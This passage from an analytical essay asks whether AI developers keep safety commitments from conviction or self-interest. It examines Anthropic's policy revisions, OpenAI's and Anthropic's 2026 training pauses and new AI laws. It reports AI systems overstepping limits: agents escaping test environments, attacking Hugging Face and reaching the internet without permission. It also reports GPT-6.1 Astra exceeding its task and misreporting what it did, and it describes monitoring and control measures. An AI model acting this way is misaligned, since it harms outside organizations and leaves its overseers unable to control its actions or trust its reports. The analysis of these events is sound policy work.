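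The bigger change may be in what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to do more in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions. If "strong evidence" means 90% confidence, the second promise commits Anthropic only to what a company with *g* = 2.1 would do in the two-company game, and that value of *g* is barely high enough for a company to keep its safeguards at all. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

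### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, Anthropic made the change because its expectations of rivals' behavior had changed, not because a rival had defected. Norms in Bicchieri's sense weaken in this way, but a company that cared only about profit would also plan for a race it expected.

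There is also a moral argument that staying at the frontier may be the responsible thing to do, even at some risk, if Anthropic's presence there makes AI safer. But the same argument would excuse almost any weakening of commitments as long as another developer was worse. It also depends on Anthropic's presence making AI safer, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

Anthropic also gave a political reason in February 2026, saying that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic has since done so. In June, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported on its proposals for such a power. In November its chief executive called for laws that would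 limit how fast AI can improve itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This campaigning makes it more believable that rivals were the real obstacle. It doesn't show whether Anthropic wants to restrain them out of conscience or for profit, because in the economic models self-interested companies may also want a rule that binds everyone.

Anthropic also says that no company can build some of the safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which describes five levels of security for model weights. The highest would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to stop until such security exists could mean stopping for years. But Anthropic also turned the level below into an industry recommendation, and RAND's quoted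 judgment doesn't cover that level, where the problem is presumably cost.

The last of the published reasons is that the thresholds were ambiguous, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge had shown. Version 3.0 didn't remove the ambiguity. Anthropic rewrote the new threshold for AI research in April 2026, because readers couldn't tell whether it referred to the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and rewrote it again in July. Version 3.0 did, however, make it less burdensome to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

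That may have been part of the purpose. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it to pause. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why, which Williams and Freund prefer. A critic could object that Anthropic could instead have funded the safeguards early enough to avoid the choice, but that might also have meant falling behind.

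### Later revisions

Anthropic had revised the policy before and has kept revising it since. The table is based on the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apart from the broader exception, which comes from Williams and Freund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

| Version | Looser | Stricter or clearer |
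|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader exception for rivals; full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; strongest safeguards become recommendations | Risk Reports and Roadmap |
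| 3.1, April 2026 | | Says that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trust can demand outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons requires a model to replace rare experts | Threshold covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public report |

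Many of the rules were loosened for sensible reasons. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of tests three days late, then doubled the interval between tests because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. It also excluded insider threats from its security standard, saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere. But it made that change in the same month the standard first took effect. A company that relaxes rules when they begin to constrain it could give a good reason each time and still end up with much weaker rules.

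The July version also narrowed the threshold for AI research, so that it isn't crossed unless the overall pace of AI progress rises. For example, if progress would slow to 0.4 times its previous pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the previous pace, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, even though progress is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, for which continued acceleration matters more than the size of AI's contribution.

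On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this conclusion on future models and its overall rate of progress. Only a day earlier, Zinner adds, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Outside reviewers had already questioned Anthropic's August assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2.

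The early declaration supports Anthropic's argument about incentives. Once meeting the threshold could no longer trigger a compulsory pause, the company declared the threshold met before it was required to. But it did so in a document for investors, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out an important risk. Under the old policy, it might have made the same disclosure for fear of a lawsuit.

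Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue several projects, such as keeping complete records of its AI development and using AI to help search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. It must also submit its reports to outside review. It doesn't have to stop unless one of its promises about competitors applies.

Twenty days later, Anthropic nonetheless postponed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now thinks the industry must slow down.

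About nine months after deleting its pause commitment, Anthropic paused anyway, so the deletion was a poor forecast of what it would do. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. Under the new one, Anthropic chose a six-week pause itself and will decide in January whether that was enough. The difference between the policies will be tested if the work is unfinished in January and a rival is about to release something better.

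### Stated reasons and selective attention

Several people have to approve a company's explanation for a reversal. One director may have voted for version 3.0 because she feared losing customers, another because he thought the thresholds unworkable, and a third because she trusted the person who drafted it. The published reasons are the ones they could all accept. OpenAI may likewise have sincerely wanted clearer rules on military use but changed its policy for other reasons. Meeting minutes, or messages that a court forced a company to disclose, would be better evidence than a blog post.

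Reversals also get far more attention than promises kept. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Reaching the goal got much less attention than the loss of the pause commitment.

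Uneven reporting can greatly distort a casual reader's impression. If companies make 100 promises and break 10, and journalists report 90% of the broken promises but only 5% of the kept ones, readers will hear of 9 broken promises and about 4.5 kept ones. They may conclude that companies break two-thirds of their promises, when the true figure is a tenth. The kept promises may also have been easier to keep. Finishing a research project ahead of schedule doesn't offset withdrawing a promise to stop training, when stopping might have cost billions.

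Some failures also escape attention. The shortage of computing power at OpenAI came to light only after resignations, and Anthropic's broader exception for rivals was in a footnote. The record also depends on how much each company promised. Anthropic, which promised the most, has the longest record of weakening or withdrawing commitments, while Mistral has no safety framework and so has nothing comparable to reverse.

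## Cases where developers accepted a cost for safety

A company can easily publish a safety promise whether or not it means to keep it. Costly restraint, a safety practice that a developer keeps or adopts at a visible loss of money, time or market position, is harder to fake. Suppose that delaying a model by a month loses a developer $100 million in sales. A company that cares only about profit may promise the delay, but it won't go through with it unless it expects to recover the money in some other way.

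It could do that by avoiding another loss, such as a lawsuit, or by improving its reputation. Subtracting both from the loss gives the least that the executives must have valued restraint for its own sake:

least value of restraint itself = loss − other losses avoided − gain in reputation.

If a delay costs $100 million, saves $50 million in expected legal costs and earns $30 million worth of goodwill, the executives must have valued restraint itself at $20 million or more. If it saves $80 million in legal costs instead, the delay pays for itself, and we can't infer anything from it about the executives' norms or convictions. This calculation should use the figures the executives expected when they decided, which may be very different from what happened later.

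For each case, we can ask whether the loss was real, whether the alternative would have led to a larger loss, and whether the company would have done the same thing if no one were watching and it had no reputation to gain. Outsiders can rarely put dollar figures on the answers, but rough answers are often enough to rule out an explanation.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. A model at that threshold can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

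OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

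| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI begins its two-week pause |
| August 7 | OpenAI says Astra may have reached the Critical threshold |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the pause, with its largest run still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Another OpenAI agent gets out of its test environment |
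| September 25 | OpenAI announces a second halt |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company kept a promise when it slowed Astra down. But the two-week pause began before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, so the framework probably didn't require it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as a step taken after the incident to make its training systems more secure. An accident seems to have led OpenAI to do more than it had promised.

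### What the slowdown cost

Monitoring is the most lasting burden. OpenAI now runs automatic detectors on its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

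Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls the computing power used for monitoring "a fifth of the machine", but that would be true only if OpenAI monitored everything it ran. If the monitored work takes up 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring it uses another 6%. That is still a substantial amount, and the monitoring continues after the pause ends. OpenAI also says it already uses this computing power for monitoring, unlike the share it once promised its alignment team.

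OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

Lost sales could easily have been larger. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". If a new model raises revenue by 5%, each week without it costs OpenAI about $26 million. Sam Altman said that the pause would also affect later releases, and those losses are even harder to estimate. The loss was probably real but small for a company of OpenAI's size.

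### Would carrying on have cost more?

If OpenAI had cared only about profit, it might well still have paused to fix its systems, because much of the danger fell on the company itself. Its own agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened off customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

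Fear of legislation is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI's two-week pause began in late July, before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after the threat, and raises the question of how much the threat influenced the decision. It may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause, or how long it held back the larger run. In September, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so executives had little reason to expect the White House to force a slowdown.

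A source told Axios that the incident had also started a broader shift in how people at the developers thought about building more powerful models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Researchers were worried partly because the problem turned out to be more widespread than they had first thought. A higher estimate of the danger gives both selfish and unselfish people more reason to pause, so the timing of the pause doesn't show whether norms or incentives caused it.

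The timing of OpenAI's slowdown counts against the explanation that the company follows safety norms only when its rivals do. OpenAI announced the slowdown four days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Self-protection or conviction would better explain OpenAI's decision.

### Before anyone was watching

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack on Hugging Face until about a week later.

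We would expect this from a company that skimps on safety where outsiders can't check, but also from one that made an honest mistake about where the danger was. In either case, OpenAI accepted the cost of much wider monitoring only after the lack of it had caused a public embarrassment. The two-week pause is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would do unobserved. OpenAI didn't announce it until later, but the attack was already public when the pause began, so the company knew that people would ask what it had done.

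### The second halt and the shelved model

The August safeguards did not prevent another incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent in a test gained unauthorized access to the internet on September 20. (A later Reuters story gives the date as September 2, but Kahn was writing within a week of the incident.) OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and this time also stopped running its most capable models internally. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

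OpenAI resumed training on October 1, with no internet access for the frontier models being trained, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A company can give up a lot for safety and still not become safe enough, so the size of its sacrifice is evidence about its motives but doesn't show how safe it has become.

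Between the halt and the restart, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

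OpenAI lost the extra sales a better model would have brought, but it had other new models to sell in the meantime. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models a week before the cancellation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement.

Releasing GPT-6.1 could well have hurt OpenAI more than not releasing it. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI had also announced its second halt only three days earlier. If GPT-6.1 had broken into someone's systems after release, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had ignored its own test results.

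On the third question, OpenAI does a little better here than in August. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the company confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so OpenAI made the decision before the public knew there was one to make. This isn't strong evidence of restraint for its own sake, because executives may have expected or wanted the story to come out.

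### A safety pause or a failing training run?

Some online commenters doubted that OpenAI had paused training for safety, according to *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some of them thought the pause was just marketing, and others asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI check that it had made its systems more secure. A training run can also go badly for ordinary technical reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is why a developer paused. OpenAI had a motive to describe a technical delay as a safety pause, because that would sound much better to investors, who were already disappointed with its growth.

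The failing-run theory doesn't fit Astra well. OpenAI released the model within a month of slowing it down, and it was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that it was safer. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, the models worked on very hard tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, but we would expect results like these if the company had used some of the delay to work on safety.

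The sceptics' theory that safety was an excuse is harder to reject for the large run that OpenAI held back until August 28 and for GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had also been a disappointing programmer, a safety problem would have been a convenient excuse. With agents, though, safety and product quality are harder to separate than the sceptics suggest. A model that ignores its instructions and hides what it did fails on both, and a company could cancel it for both reasons.

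*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If outside evaluators could read that documentation along with the run's performance data, they could tell whether a company had stopped a promising run or a failing one.

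OpenAI is also rewriting the framework whose Critical threshold Astra reached. The company says the current version, much of which dates from 2023, no longer covers the dangers it faces, and that it wants a broader approach. That may be true, but outsiders have reason to check whether the new version still requires safeguards during development, because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment shortly before it might have become expensive.

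### Anthropic's quieter pause

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one of them, a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a better model.

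Anthropic disclosed its pause only around the start of September, which is odd if it wanted credit for caution. The pause of several weeks had probably begun by mid-August, when Anthropic was publicly saying that its safeguards made one unnecessary for its most capable models. In September it also said that it had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. Compared with OpenAI's announcement, these actions are better evidence that a company will make sacrifices for safety when the public doesn't know about them. But Anthropic may also have benefited from staying silent, because disclosing the pause would have undermined its claim that its safeguards were good enough.

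Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. A company that decides when to pause also decides when to resume. Even if it is sincere, its rivals can't count on it to pause again, so its restraint does little to convince them that a norm exists.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

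In early 2026 Anthropic risked a much larger and more public loss. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

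Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop the exceptions and threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The label prevents defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

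Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On March 26, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for taking its position in public. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic able to work for other federal agencies that spring but shut out of defense contracts.

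The contract was a minor loss, worth less than 2% of the revenue Anthropic later reported for the second quarter alone. The label was a much bigger threat, since defense contractors include many of the largest companies in America. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was suing, and its revenue kept growing quickly. But Hegseth had made his threat before Anthropic refused, so Amodei and his colleagues knew they were risking much more than the contract.

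Giving in would also have had drawbacks for Anthropic. Many of its staff had joined because of its principles, and some might have left. The refusal also brought good publicity, and within days Claude's app was at the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Executives could have predicted some of this support, but it is much harder to believe they expected it to be worth more than their government business and the goodwill of a hostile administration. Incentives alone therefore explain this case less well than they explain the training pauses.

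Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose but said its contract included protections against the same two uses. Anthropic went to court rather than drop its exceptions to win the business back. According to the table of predictions above, a developer that keeps a practice after a rival drops it is acting on conviction. But it is debatable whether OpenAI had dropped the practice, and by then a retreat would have badly damaged Anthropic's reputation.

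Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that its leaders cared about the exceptions themselves, and not only about how the company would look. The talks began in private, and the military would have used Claude on classified networks where the public couldn't see it. Anthropic could have accepted vaguer wording at that stage with little risk that customers would find out what it had allowed. Instead, it held out long enough for the dispute to become public.

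Anthropic's leaders were not equally firm about everything. The company's new safety framework, which omitted the pause commitment, took effect in the same week as the refusal. The two decisions are compatible if its leaders objected on principle to particular uses of Claude but thought that stopping development unilaterally would achieve nothing. The mixed position described earlier attributed practices that required little sacrifice to norms and those that required a large one to incentives. The dispute does not fit that division well, because Anthropic kept the two exceptions even when doing so required a large sacrifice.

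### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download the weights of its leading models, gave up some capability for safety. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

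The previous model scored 33% on the test, and the new one scores 81%. That gain of 48 points is 83% of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the removal, though the removal also doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general standing. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it ahead of other models with downloadable weights. Moonshot may have lost some customers who wanted the model for security research, but probably not many.

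Releasing Kimi without this change to its training would have been unusually risky. OpenAI can monitor its users and cut off an attacker, but Moonshot can do neither once someone has downloaded its weights. Changing the training is therefore one of the few safeguards that stay with the model, although a skilled user could train it further to restore some of what Moonshot removed. If criminals used Kimi in a major attack, foreign governments might ban it and Chinese regulators might punish the company. Even a developer with no interest in safety for its own sake could easily accept a score 9.5 points lower on a test to avoid that.

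Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so Moonshot could have kept the material without attracting much attention. Instead it removed the material and published both scores. That earned it credit for caution and also showed potential customers that it could build a model that scored 90.5%. It would be more revealing if independent testers found similar gaps in later models that Moonshot hadn't advertised as safer.

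## What changed when laws and government demands changed

Developers don't choose when a law takes effect, though they do choose when to pause their own training or rewrite their own promises. New laws are therefore well suited to the timing test of whether a practice changed after the law did.

### Four sets of rules

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened a working group to draft a policy for frontier models. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no audit requirement. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose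 model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Two more American laws take effect in January 2027, one in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and one in Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

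| Rules | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Give the European Commission a safety framework and a report on each new model; use outside evaluators, with exceptions; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
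| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was about $1 million every 20 minutes. At that rate, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $800 million. A fine of California's size could persuade a company to write a document, but by itself it could hardly persuade one to hold back a valuable model.

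### What developers did once the duties applied

SB 53 doesn't seem to have prompted any leading developer to publish its first framework. The five developers in the Future of Life Institute's index that had a framework in June 2026, five months after the law took effect, had all been on METR's list the previous December. The four without one are all based outside the United States, so the law mostly bound companies that were already doing what it required.

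One of those four, Mistral, signed the European Code. Signatories give their frameworks to the Commission but have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outsiders can't see. Meta refused to sign the Code but published a framework anyway.

The law had a clearer effect on what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks became fuller as the deadlines approached, and Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to detail its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so without waiting to see whether SB 53 would survive, although President Trump had ordered the Justice Department eight days earlier to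 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Given its date, the document was almost certainly a response to the law. It is much less clear whether the law changed what Anthropic did, since Anthropic says much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

Disclosures of accidents also increased in SB 53's first year. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. But the law requires companies to report to state officials, not the public. The reporting requirement mainly covers incidents in which someone dies or is hurt, along with some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The companies probably told the public more than the law required, perhaps because the victims might have disclosed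 the incidents first.

### Laws that copied the companies

A law and a company's practice may match because lawmakers copied the company. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* noted, before the bill passed, that most frontier companies were already doing versions of what it required. Such reverse causation makes high compliance a poor measure of a law's effect. Suppose a law covers ten companies, nine of which already publish frameworks. If all ten do so a year later, compliance is 100%, but the law has changed what at most one company does.

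What happened to SB 1047 fits this account. SB 53 kept its requirement for frameworks, which the industry already had, but dropped the yearly audits, which would have been new.

Companies can also help to pass the laws that bind them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it (Anthropic, 2025). The company had little to lose, since it already had a framework and the law would impose the same requirements on rivals that had done less. But a company that sincerely wanted every developer to be more open would also have endorsed the bill, so the endorsement doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

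In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a sequence he regards as normal: one company writes a policy, groups of companies make similar promises to governments, the practice becomes standard, and lawmakers then make it compulsory if too few companies follow it. If he is right, norms explain where the rules came from, and incentives may explain why the last few companies follow them.

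A law that only copies existing practice can still matter later. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. If three of the nine companies in the example above would have dropped their frameworks without the law, then the law accounts for four of the ten frameworks, the three it preserved and the one it added, but a before-and-after comparison would show only the added one.

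### Anthropic's legal minimum and its own rules

Anthropic now has the Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting SB 53 and other legal requirements, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Having both makes it possible to compare what the law requires with what the company chooses to add. The table compares the compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December 2025, with version 3.0 of the scaling policy.

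| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research |
| Main contents | How Anthropic tests for these dangers, reduces them, protects model weights and responds to incidents | Safeguards for each threshold, public Risk Reports, a Roadmap of goals and outside review in some cases |
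| If Anthropic breaks it | California can seek a fine | Anthropic's reputation suffers |

Anthropic's compliance framework under SB 53 covers more dangers than its voluntary policy. In February 2026 the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. It didn't explain why, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. SB 53 treats all of them as possible sources of catastrophe, so the law still requires Anthropic to address them in its framework, even though the company no longer requires this of itself. The practical difference may be small, since Anthropic continues to test its models' hacking skills.

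The voluntary policy goes further than the law on the dangers it does cover, especially by requiring Anthropic to explain publicly why it is proceeding despite the risk. But Williams and Freund note that the information in the Risk Reports resembles what SB 53 and the European Code already require companies to send to officials. The law may therefore explain much of the work of compiling the reports, leaving publication as the voluntary part.

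Keeping the documents separate also leaves Anthropic freer to change its voluntary policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to justify any major change to it. A promise in the compliance framework is therefore enforceable, while the same promise in the voluntary policy probably isn't. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't prevent it. A company would want its rules outside the legal document if it expected to loosen them, or if it wanted to promise more than the law required without risking fines for missing ambitious goals.

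### When federal pressure fell

If legal pressure sustained safety practices, those practices should have weakened when the pressure was lifted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

Three weeks later, governments and companies met in Paris for an AI summit. Wildeford, writing from the summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and an update from Google DeepMind. Five of the twelve frameworks METR later counted therefore appeared just after federal pressure fell.

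The companies still faced outside pressure, though. At Seoul, most of them had promised to publish frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, and missing the deadline would have embarrassed them in front of several governments. Biden's order had never required frameworks, so a better test would be whether developers kept sharing test results with the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let its AI Safety Institute test their models, and both kept working with the institute after the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Their cooperation was voluntary, but both companies also wanted government contracts.

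In the same weeks, Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons. The change of administration may have made that easier, but it evidently didn't cause a general retreat from safety commitments, since Google DeepMind updated its safety framework at about the same time.

### Orders, requests and an accord

In 2026 the Trump administration began intervening in model releases. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing system, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one emerged anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its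 two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The legal order is enough to explain Anthropic's withdrawal, without any appeal to norms. OpenAI's case is less clear. It could in theory have refused a request, but a company has more reason to comply when the request comes from a government that can take its best products off the market for 19 days.

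Government pressure has not always favored caution. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for restricting the military's use of Claude. A company that simply tried to please the federal government would have loosened its safeguards in February and then restricted its releases in June.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

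- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

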